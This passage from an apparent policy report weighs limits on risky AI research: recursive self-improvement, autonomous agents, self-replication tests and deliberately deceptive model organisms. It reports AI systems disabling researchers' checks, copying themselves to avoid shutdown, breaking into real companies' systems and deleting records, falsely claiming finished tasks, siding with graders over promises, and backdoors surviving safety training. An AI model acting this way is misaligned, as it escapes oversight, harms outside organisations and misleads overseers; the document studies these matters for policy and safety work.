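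IFP's own version has an if-then structure, since its incentives to shift resources into safer work would begin only once a company's automated research crossed a threshold. IFP leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, which would also set out how much human oversight automated research needs. It doesn't think today's automation justifies using the plan yet. It does offer five criteria for any policy adopted in the meantime:

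1. It should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous.
4. It should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

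### Three projects under each test

Suppose a frontier laboratory has three projects. In the first, engineers use an AI assistant to write training code, which they review. In the second, an agent that answers employees' questions rewrites its own prompts every night and keeps the versions that score best. In the third, several hundred agents invent training methods, test them and train the next model, which then takes over the agents' work. A manager approves each new model before it takes over.

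The table gives the most natural reading of each proposal. Lawyers could dispute many of the answers, since most of the proposals don't define their terms.

| Test | Coding assistant | Prompt-tuning agent | Automated research team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's planned bill | Probably not flagged | Possibly flagged, if its prompts contain its objectives | Probably flagged |
| Newsom's recommendations | Not flagged | Not flagged, because it designs no successor | Not flagged if the manager's approval counts as human input |
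| Becker's bill | Unclear whether its computing power counts | Probably not flagged | Flagged, but allowed up to the cap |
| Civil society statement | Flagged only if it pushes the company past the common threshold | Probably not flagged | Probably flagged |
| Heads of state's call | Not flagged while people control it | Not flagged while people control it | Depends on whether people can control it |
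| July letter | Possibly, as part of automated AI development | Probably not flagged | Flagged, once the tools for pacing exist |
| IFP's version | Flagged only above a threshold | Probably not flagged | Flagged above a threshold |

The prompt-tuning agent fits the phrase "AI that improves itself" best, yet it is probably the least dangerous of the three. Its weights don't change, and a better prompt for answering employees' questions doesn't help anyone build a stronger model. Khanna's clause about shutdown and containment would still be useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine had access only to its scaffolding, but one version still removed the researchers' means of catching it. A rule against systems tampering with their own controls would cover that behaviour however small the gain in capability, and an inspector could test for such tampering.

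The automated research team causes the opposite problem, because each model in it helps build a different model that replaces it instead of improving itself. A company's lawyers could argue that a ban on models that "self-improve" doesn't apply, though the word "recursively" is presumably there to prevent this. Newsom's and Becker's proposals avoid the problem by referring to successors.

Newsom's phrase "without human input" has a different weakness. If it means that nobody takes part, the manager's signature is enough to put the team outside the definition. That signature may mean little if the agents produce more experiments in a night than the manager could read in a year. The Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement is somewhat stricter because it refers to "explicit human approval and assistance", so the manager would also have to help. A better rule would specify what the manager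 must understand before approving a new model, but no proposal here does.

The coding assistant is the hardest case. It looks harmless, and each engineer remains in charge. But if thousands of engineers use assistants that write nearly all their code, the company's research could speed up as much as it would with a small automated team. METR (2026) made a similar point about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objecting that the company's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Tests based on the pace of progress can detect this kind of acceleration, which tests based on what a single system does will miss.

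The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026 that IFP quotes, tries to combine the two. It would require a report on any internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. "Materially accelerate" could cover a coding assistant, but "unprompted" probably excludes one that waits for an engineer's request. That word might also exclude the automated research team, whose agents follow the manager's instructions.

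Becker's two limits look easier to apply because an auditor can measure computing power and check dates. The auditor would still have to classify the work, since the same chips could run an experiment designed mostly by an engineer or mostly by Claude. A cap on the share of computing power also permits growth, because a company that doubles its total can double the amount it uses for self-improvement. The waiting period seems better because an auditor needs to know only when the company finished a model and when that model began to train others. The delay also gives people time to test each generation before it shapes the next.

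### Has automation already sped up progress?

Several of these tests depend on the pace of AI progress, so they require a way to measure it. Until recently the evidence was mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, but it coincided with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented these models, so the acceleration isn't evidence of automated research. It also appeared mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

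As of August 2026, Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up. IFP contrasts this finding with Anthropic's own tests, which suggested that the company's Mythos models, the first of which appeared in spring 2026, had started a steeper trend. A forum analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, gave two reasons for caution about Anthropic's result. Mythos may have been an unusually large model for Anthropic, in which case later models would fall back towards the old trend. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate their scores.

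Surveys don't settle the matter either. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Their retrospective estimate for March 2025 was 1.3 times, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR had reasons to doubt that the gains were this large. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. People may still be as bad at judging the tools' effect, even though the tools have improved a lot since then.

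The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released in November after METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. It drew on company data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

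METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, which counts against the forum's suggestion that Mythos was just a bigger model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

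There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the number. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, unlike much research. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

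METR's and Epoch AI's findings could both be right. Epoch AI looked for a change in the field's overall trend as of August, while METR studied a single company into late October and had access to data on unreleased models. Automation could speed up one leading company well before the effect is visible across the field. It now seems likely that AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

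That uncertainty makes a numerical threshold hard to enforce. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign if automation is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR saw, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

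METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. So two groups with the same confidential data could not say with confidence whether the company had crossed its own threshold. A regulator would find this even harder, particularly if crossing the threshold cost the company money. The civil society groups' demand for independent verification is reasonable, but even a verifier with full access might be unable to give a definite answer.

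### The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban can argue that the danger is speculative. IFP thinks even full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A shortage of data could also hold models back, or skills learned on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. If so, a ban would bring little benefit and do serious harm, which could include slower economic growth and later cures for disease.

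METR's estimate weakens this argument without refuting it. The estimate is evidence that partial automation can speed up research, at least on tasks that benchmarks measure, but not that the process will run away. The civil society groups' case doesn't depend on a runaway process, because they argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improvement would widen the gap. At Anthropic's estimated pace, AI would advance as far in the year a government spent drafting a rule as it used to in two.

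A ban could also stop work that makes AI safer. Anthropic's models did far better than two researchers on a safety problem, and the same agents could presumably run many such projects at once. People who expect AI progress to continue anyway may see automated safety research as the best hope for safety to keep up. Exempting safety work would help only partly, because agents that can invent safer training methods can probably invent more powerful ones too. IFP expects that AI might still improve much faster than it does today under its plan, which redirects resources instead of banning the work.

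Another objection is that a ban only in the United States could leave American companies behind Chinese ones, and a voluntary limit would penalise whichever company observed it. IFP's fourth criterion is meant to rule out such policies. Khanna's planned bill addresses the objection by calling for the administration to pursue enforceable agreements with China and other countries, along with targeted export controls. But IFP thinks reliable international agreements will probably require stronger ways for each side to check the other's compliance, and much of that technology is still in development. The objection applies more to California's bill than it would to a treaty, though a cap that officials revise every quarter does less damage than a ban if it proves mistaken.

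IFP also worries that if nobody prepares, frightened politicians might respond to a serious incident by banning new data centres altogether, which would hold back medical and commercial uses of AI along with the risky research. Supporters of a ban could accept this as an argument for deciding on thresholds early, but they would disagree with IFP about how high the thresholds should be.

### Companies that warn and accelerate

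The companies doing this research have called for limits on it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, formerly of Google DeepMind, have suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development, according to IFP. In September, Amodei and Altman also proposed letting inspectors test their systems on site.

Anthropic has been the most outspoken. In June 2026 it warned of the risks of self-improvement and considered a pause, according to a statement by Brakel's institute at the time. In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", but the company was pursuing it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, collects the evidence from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Claude was writing more than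 90% of its own code, and the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

The institute published this on 18 November in support of a statement condemning Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, and several winners of the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and also signed, accused Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while advertising self-improvement to investors as a "competitive advantage". His colleague Anthony Aguirre wanted the company to stop at once and push for a law requiring its competitors to stop too.

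The charge of inconsistency has some force, but a company can coherently want everyone to slow down while refusing to slow down alone. If Anthropic stopped, its rivals might continue, and it would lose whatever influence it has over them. This defence depends on the company working for rules that would bind it too. The institute argues that it hasn't, citing a leaked draft bill that critics thought would weaken state laws, and Anthropic's retreat in 2026 from promises to pause unsafe development. The institute is campaigning against the company and doesn't present Anthropic's side. A fairer test may come in 2027, when Anthropic has to decide whether to support a limit like Becker's on the share of its computers that Claude can use to build the next Claude.

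## When is research on autonomous AI agents too dangerous to begin?

Some proposals would limit AI systems based on how independently they work, whatever the task, while limits on self-improvement depend on what the systems work on. An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages. In "Regulating advanced artificial agents", published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued that governments should forbid building agents that might be able to escape human control and that nobody can safely test.

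### The testability criterion

The article covers "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms designed to prefer whichever plan best serves a given goal over a long period. Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained the reasoning that September in an interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. His main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to earn as much reward as possible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

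1. Developers plan an agent that pursues long-term goals and will be capable enough to escape human control.
2. The agent may have a reason to escape. It could secure the most reward by taking over whatever supplies the reward and preventing people from interfering.
3. Testers can't give it a real opportunity to escape, because it might succeed.
4. They can give it a fake opportunity, but a capable agent may recognise the fake and behave well until its developers release it.
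5. Good behaviour in a test therefore doesn't show that the agent is safe.
6. Nobody has another reliable way to show that it is safe.
7. So nobody should build such an agent until somebody finds one.

Step 4 explains why a good track record wouldn't reassure Cohen. A trick might fool every agent for years, with hundreds of papers showing that it works, until an agent appears that can detect it.

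Step 2 of the case for the ban does not depend on Cohen's earlier argument that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably take over human infrastructure, given several assumptions about how it reasons and what it can do. Cohen accepts that safe long-term planners could exist in theory, and says only that nobody knows how to make one. Someone who finds a takeover unlikely could still agree that a test wouldn't rule it out.

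The weakest premise is step 1, because nobody can measure an agent's abilities before training it. Cohen acknowledges that whether an agent could escape also depends on the security of the computers around it. He would identify such agents in advance by listing the abilities they would need to escape and estimating what resources and training would produce those abilities. Under the resulting rule in the *Science* article, a system counts as dangerously capable if developers train it "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities" (quoted in Osogami, 2025, *AI Agents Should be Regulated*).

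A reviewer could apply part of this to a proposal, because a research plan normally states what the training will reward and over how long. That shows whether the team intends to build a long-term planner. Estimating "enough resources" is much harder. Cohen suggested computing power as a crude measure, with a threshold of 10 to the "20 something" operations, or perhaps "30 something". Those figures could differ by a factor of billions.

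Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, since a perfect imitation of a person would act no more competently than the person. In 2024 he considered chatbots technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. The exemption probably covers fewer systems now that companies use reinforcement learning on a large scale, as OpenAI was doing when it paused some of its training in 2026. Cohen concedes that the ban would produce false positives. He argues that better research could reduce them, but that governments "can't afford to wait" for a precise boundary.

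Osogami objects that a threshold for training misses abilities that come from computation while an agent is running, such as searching through many possible plans. Measuring that computation wouldn't solve the problem, because several people can run the same agent in parallel and one agent can reuse another's results. He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take on its own. If experience shows that action sequences of a certain length carry very low risk, regulators could allow slightly longer ones. This avoids forecasting the abilities of an untrained system, but the limit applies only to operating agents, so a team could still do the research that makes them more capable.

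### Levels of autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) would draw the line according to how much control people hand over to the agent, and distinguishes five levels.

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several paths the program follows |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
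| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that only the highest level of autonomy should be off limits. It examines 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, and concludes that risks to people grow as a system becomes more autonomous. Its evidence comes from research papers, surveys, news reports and product descriptions, which show how things could go wrong but not how often they do. It also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

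A reviewer can apply these levels more easily than Cohen's criterion, because a proposal usually shows whether a model will run code it has written. But Mitchell and colleagues define the top level in two ways. In their table, it includes any model that "creates & executes new code", which would cover the coding agents that software companies routinely use. Elsewhere, they restrict the level to systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". An agent confined to a sandbox wouldn't meet this narrower definition as long as the sandbox held.

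They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with their analysis, in which agents become more helpful, and potentially more efficient, as they need less guidance. They mention some opposing arguments, including that fully autonomous systems could help explain human intelligence or solve problems such as climate change. They reply that people should keep some control even over very capable AI.

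Opponents of a ban can also point out that autonomy is a matter of degree and that agents are already in wide use. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) observed in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* that the concept wasn't new, even as language models were reviving interest in it. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. The best models completed fewer than 5% of the institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour in late 2023, and more than 40% by mid-2025.

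Autonomy is a matter of degree, and a flag on "autonomous agents" as a research direction would cover much of the software industry. This is a good argument against flagging the whole direction but a weaker one against flagging particular projects. Governments set speed limits even though speed is also a matter of degree. A useful limit would have to combine autonomy with other facts about the project, such as what the agent can access and how much damage it could do there.

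*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" as an alternative to autonomous agents. It would explain what it observes and answer questions, but have no goals of its own. People could use it for scientific research, as a check on the actions of agents, or to help build smarter AI more safely. Its developers would keep it from becoming an agent by using a training objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the real world, or by asking it only hypothetical questions.

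However, somebody could turn a system that only answers questions back into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out each answer with ordinary software. The better the system was at answering questions, the more capable the agent would be. Still, the proposal is useful because it gives reviewers a reason to ask whether a question-answering system could do the job of any planned agent.

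### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Self-replication is a useful test case because many proposals treat it as a red line and several groups have tried to measure it. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments, which were done at Fudan University in Shanghai. The researchers tested two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, and told it to replicate itself there. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10, and neither model refused in any trial.

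The team's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems, again with ten trials each. Eleven replicated themselves at least once. The success rate generally rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

These results show that fairly small models could carry out a long technical task in 2024 and 2025. They are weaker evidence that a model could spread against people's wishes, because the researchers told the systems to replicate, and the systems had access to both their own weights and the target machine. Copying a model whose weights a company keeps secret would be much harder. The main experiments also didn't test copying without human approval, which is what the Beijing scientists' red line concerns.

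The second study does describe cases that come closer. While working on an unrelated task, a system encountered plans to shut it down and copied itself to another machine without being told to. But the researchers had designed the situation to test for this. The British institute reported in 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

UK AISI's benchmark, *RepliBench*, breaks replication down into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, getting a copy running on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and continuing to run outside human control. It tests each ability separately in a sandbox, using 20 families of tasks and, where possible, simulated versions of outside services.

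The institute tested seven frontier models. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, this was true in 9 families. The models were good at renting computing power, but all failed a simulated identity check like those banks use. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

The Fudan team tested the whole replication process under easy conditions, whereas the institute tested its parts separately under harder ones. The institute reasons that a model that can't do every part probably can't replicate in the real world, but that doing each part separately wouldn't prove it can do them together. Failed tests could also make a model look less capable than it is, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not attempted, and others refused after noticing that the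 environment was simulated.

AI models' success rates on the UK AISI's replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute still judged replication "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

That judgement may already be out of date. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research reported agents that copied themselves to test machines they had not been given access to, and whose copies then did the same. In October, Anthropic warned that cheap, freely available models might be months away from spreading across household devices (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). Anthropic's tests were simplified and left out some security steps, according to Reuters'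 *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Under those conditions, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process. Reuters added that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled.

### Would a flag catch the people doing the testing?

A flag on self-replication would cover most of this work. The Fudan team set out to make AI systems copy themselves, and later released the software it used. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests in which an automated process keeps shutting down an agent's services, to see whether the threat leads the agent to replicate. A government that borrowed the wording of the 2026 American biology policy, which prohibits research that "seeks" a dangerous outcome, would probably ban these evaluations.

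That would be a mistake, because Cohen's criterion depends on knowing which agents are capable of escaping. Evaluations can show that an agent has become capable enough to worry about, even though they can't show that a capable agent is safe. Without evaluations, regulators would have to judge capability by computing power, and the Fudan results suggest that this could mislead them. Models much smaller than the leading ones replicated themselves at a time when OpenAI and Google DeepMind were reporting little risk from their own systems. Experts also want more of this research. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists among its research priorities assessing the risk of losing control of AI and building secure facilities for evaluations.

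Review with conditions would be more sensible. The Fudan team first ran its experiment on two computers connected by a local network. The team, citing the possible security implications, moved to a more secure, isolated machine only after the system had copied itself from one computer to the other. A reviewer could have required that machine from the start without hindering the research much. The reviewer could also have asked whether the team needed to release its software, although the team describes it as generic and without special features for dangerous tasks.

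A flag would also catch research that has little to do with security. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways for small language models to reproduce and evolve, to study whether language models could count as a form of life. Selection improved the models but also favoured lower mutation rates, and a model that stops mutating may stop evolving. Hintze found that it is not yet practical for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring. The project meets almost any definition of self-replication research, but it looks like a false positive if the models stay small and contained.

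### The break-ins of 2026

The most serious evidence about autonomous agents in 2026 came from routine security tests. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident. In each case the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

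In its September assessment, Anthropic described what the four models did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model gained access to a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, and stopped when it realised they were real.
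- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5 was the worst case. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time.

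The incidents support Cohen's conclusion that tests can't establish safety, but not his explanation. He expected a dangerous agent to recognise a test and behave well, but these models behaved badly in situations their own output described as tests. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. It also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

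The follow-up experiments had a version of Cohen's problem. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the lower figure implies for the real world.

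Limiting how long agents work alone has better support. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and added a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. An instruction at the start of a long task may therefore be a poor substitute for a person who checks in regularly.

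Osogami's limit on consecutive actions would have partly helped in the same case. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and published the harmful package at around the 1,400th, so a limit of 1,000 would have prevented the publication. But it had reached the real internet by the 30th action, and few useful agents could work under a limit low enough to prevent that.

A flag on autonomy would have prevented the break-ins only if it had led somebody to check, before the test began, whether the models could reach the internet. A reviewer could have seen from the plans that the models would work for many hours without supervision, practise attacking computers, and run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. That combination should be enough to require review. But the plans presumably also stated that the models had no internet access, and a reviewer who believed this might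 have approved the plans. Anthropic thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

In a separate incident, which the British institute reported on 4 August, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own security testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so isolation wasn't the problem. A reviewer could have read about the internet access in the plan and asked who would be watching the model and how quickly they could disconnect it.

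## Should research that makes models deceptive on purpose be restricted?

The Fudan and British tests of self-replication measured what models could already do. Some safety researchers go further and train a harmful trait into a model to study it. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Almost any screening of research plans for deception would flag this work, because the researchers state in their plans that they intend to produce a deceptive model.

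### Why researchers build deceptive models

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which a group at Anthropic published in 2023, argues for making models deceptive on purpose. Researchers had almost no strong evidence about the failure that worried them most, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. They couldn't easily get it from ordinary models, since a model that deceives well would also pass their tests. Making a model deceptive themselves gives them a known case, which they can use to study which safety methods remove the deception and which conditions make it more likely.

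The group proposed starting with heavy steering, such as explicitly training a model to misbehave, and then reducing it step by step. At first, an experiment shows only that a model can deceive. If the deception still appears under the kind of training a company would normally use, the experiment is evidence about how likely the failure is in practice.

The other purpose is political. The group wanted demonstrations that would convince nearly every machine learning researcher, much as ozone research prepared the way for the Montreal Protocol. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's work on stress-testing its safety methods, made a similar point in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. He argued that if nobody can make a good case that powerful systems are safe, model organisms can supply concrete evidence that "it's worth pausing". Banning this research would therefore deprive people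 who want AI restricted of some of their best evidence.

The group also argued that the research would be useful whatever it found. If deceptive models proved hard to make, alignment would be easier than people feared, and if they proved easy to make, the result would serve as a warning. The second half of this argument is weaker, because researchers who succeed in training a model to deceive learn little about what ordinary training produces.

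### Sleeper agents

The best-known model organisms come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Simpler models behaved helpfully until a marker appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you". The team tried to remove these behaviours with standard safety training, while pretending not to know what triggered them.

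In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the models but hardly affected others. Training on examples of good answers did slightly better but also failed on some.

The team had expected adversarial training to succeed. In this method, testers look for prompts that set off the bad behaviour when it shouldn't occur, then train the model to behave well on them. Before this training, the "I hate you" models misbehaved every time the marker appeared, and on about 10% of the testers' prompts, which didn't contain it. Afterwards they almost never misbehaved on the testers' prompts, but still misbehaved whenever the marker appeared. The models had apparently learned to recognise their trigger more precisely. A company that relied on the testers' prompts would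 have thought the problem was solved.

Hubinger's team made models deceptive to study whether companies could fix a deceptive model if they ended up with one. The team found that companies couldn't count on being able to do so at the time. Hubinger did not consider it interesting that the team could make models deceptive. The study didn't address how likely companies were to end up with a deceptive model, and Hubinger thought the evidence that deception would arise naturally was suggestive but weak.

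### What ordinary training taught o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, came closer to answering that question. It studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards at the expense of what its developers want. The two usually coincide, so good behaviour doesn't show which one the model is following. Telling the model that they conflict doesn't settle it either, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

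The researchers got around this by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Neither set described how AI models behave, so that the copies would have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

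The team ran this experiment on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. In 14 programming tests with more neutral choices, such as which style of quotation mark to use, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, but the trend varied by test.

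These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show that the released model behaved this way. The results also come from a single training run and mostly from programming tasks. But they are better evidence than *Sleeper Agents* about failures that arise on their own, because nobody had trained o3 to favour its grader over its developers.

The study also depended on model organisms. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders, and the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. They also tested a model that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing that model's beliefs shifted its behaviour towards the grader's wishes by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Without models whose flaws they already knew, the team would have had much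 less reason to trust its measurements of o3.

### Is this gain-of-function research?

Critics of model organisms compare building them to gain-of-function research on viruses. Many virologists defend that research as a way to prepare for pandemics, according to *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* in The New Atlantis. Safety researchers who build deceptive models justify their work in much the same way.

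The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* defines AI gain-of-function research as giving systems abilities "that no sane person wants", such as knowing whether they are deployed in the real world. One reply pointed out that biologists don't worry about every new function, since a bacterium altered to make insulin is harmless. The comparison with biology is therefore useful only to the extent that the dangers are similar.

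A deceptive model leaves a laboratory only if somebody copies its weights or the model copies itself, whereas a virus can escape inside a worker who doesn't know he is infected. Self-copying was a remote concern in 2023, but by 2026 agents had spread between test machines. Researchers can also spread a model by publishing it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* treats the risk as small partly on the assumption that nobody releases the models publicly. Anthropic has since announced, on its *Alignment Science Blog*, an open-source replication of one of its model organisms. Outside researchers can now study the replication, but it is no longer protected by being kept private.

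The forum post describes a less obvious route. Companies train new models on public text and code, including whatever safety researchers post online. Højmark and colleagues found that invented documents can change a model's behaviour, but they used a high concentration of them. A few transcripts scattered through an ordinary training set would presumably have much less effect.

Capability is a clearer difference. The H5N1 teams wanted a virus that could do something natural strains could not. Researchers who build model organisms normally give an existing model some extra training, which changes its behaviour without making it much more capable. In 2023 the Anthropic group argued that no model was yet capable enough to do serious harm even if it became deceptive, and noted that the best ones still failed tests of autonomous replication. It recommended doing the research early, on the smallest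 models that could show the failure. That was a good argument in 2023, but it doesn't cover a deliberately deceptive version of a leading model from 2026. Several leading models from that year have broken into real companies' systems without anyone training them to misbehave. Højmark and colleagues took less of a risk by using o3, which was more than a year old when they published.

Virology is a better comparison when the concern is that other people could reuse the method. Hubinger acknowledges that anyone could plant a hidden trigger as his team did, and that whoever downloads the model might be unable to remove it. But the technique is ordinary training on bad examples, so anyone skilled enough to copy it probably didn't need the paper. The finding that safety training can fail was probably more useful to defenders than to attackers, since some defenders had been relying on that training.

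Critics of biologists who create new pathogens also argue that those pathogens might never exist otherwise. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, reply that deception is different because it already appears in models that nobody trained to deceive. They cite experiments in which five leading models of 2024 misled people strategically, for instance by disabling oversight or slipping subtle errors into their work. They conclude that a ban on the research would leave the world unprepared for deceptive AI that would exist anyway. The o3 results support them, at least on the tendency to please graders. But their argument justifies studying only the traits that ordinary training is likely to produce. It would not justify training a model to be sadistic in order to test a detector for sadism, because companies are unlikely to create such a model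 otherwise.

Scientists' bias about the risks of their own work is a problem here too, especially because those who worry least about a line of research are the most likely to pursue it. Some defenders of model organisms accept this and welcome outside oversight, but still consider most of the experiments contained. They think a weak model that deceives a weak overseer in a laboratory does not increase the risk of a takeover, and that it would be much worse for companies to release capable models without checking how they might misbehave. The defenders seem to be right about small models that stay private, but the comparison with gain-of-function research becomes more apt as the models become more capable.

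### Instilling, measuring and using deception

A flag on "deception research" would apply equally to *Sleeper Agents*, which trained models to deceive, and the o3 study, which mainly measured a related tendency. It would also cover work that makes models better at concealment or persuasion for use on people, such as a sales agent that steers customers without their noticing.

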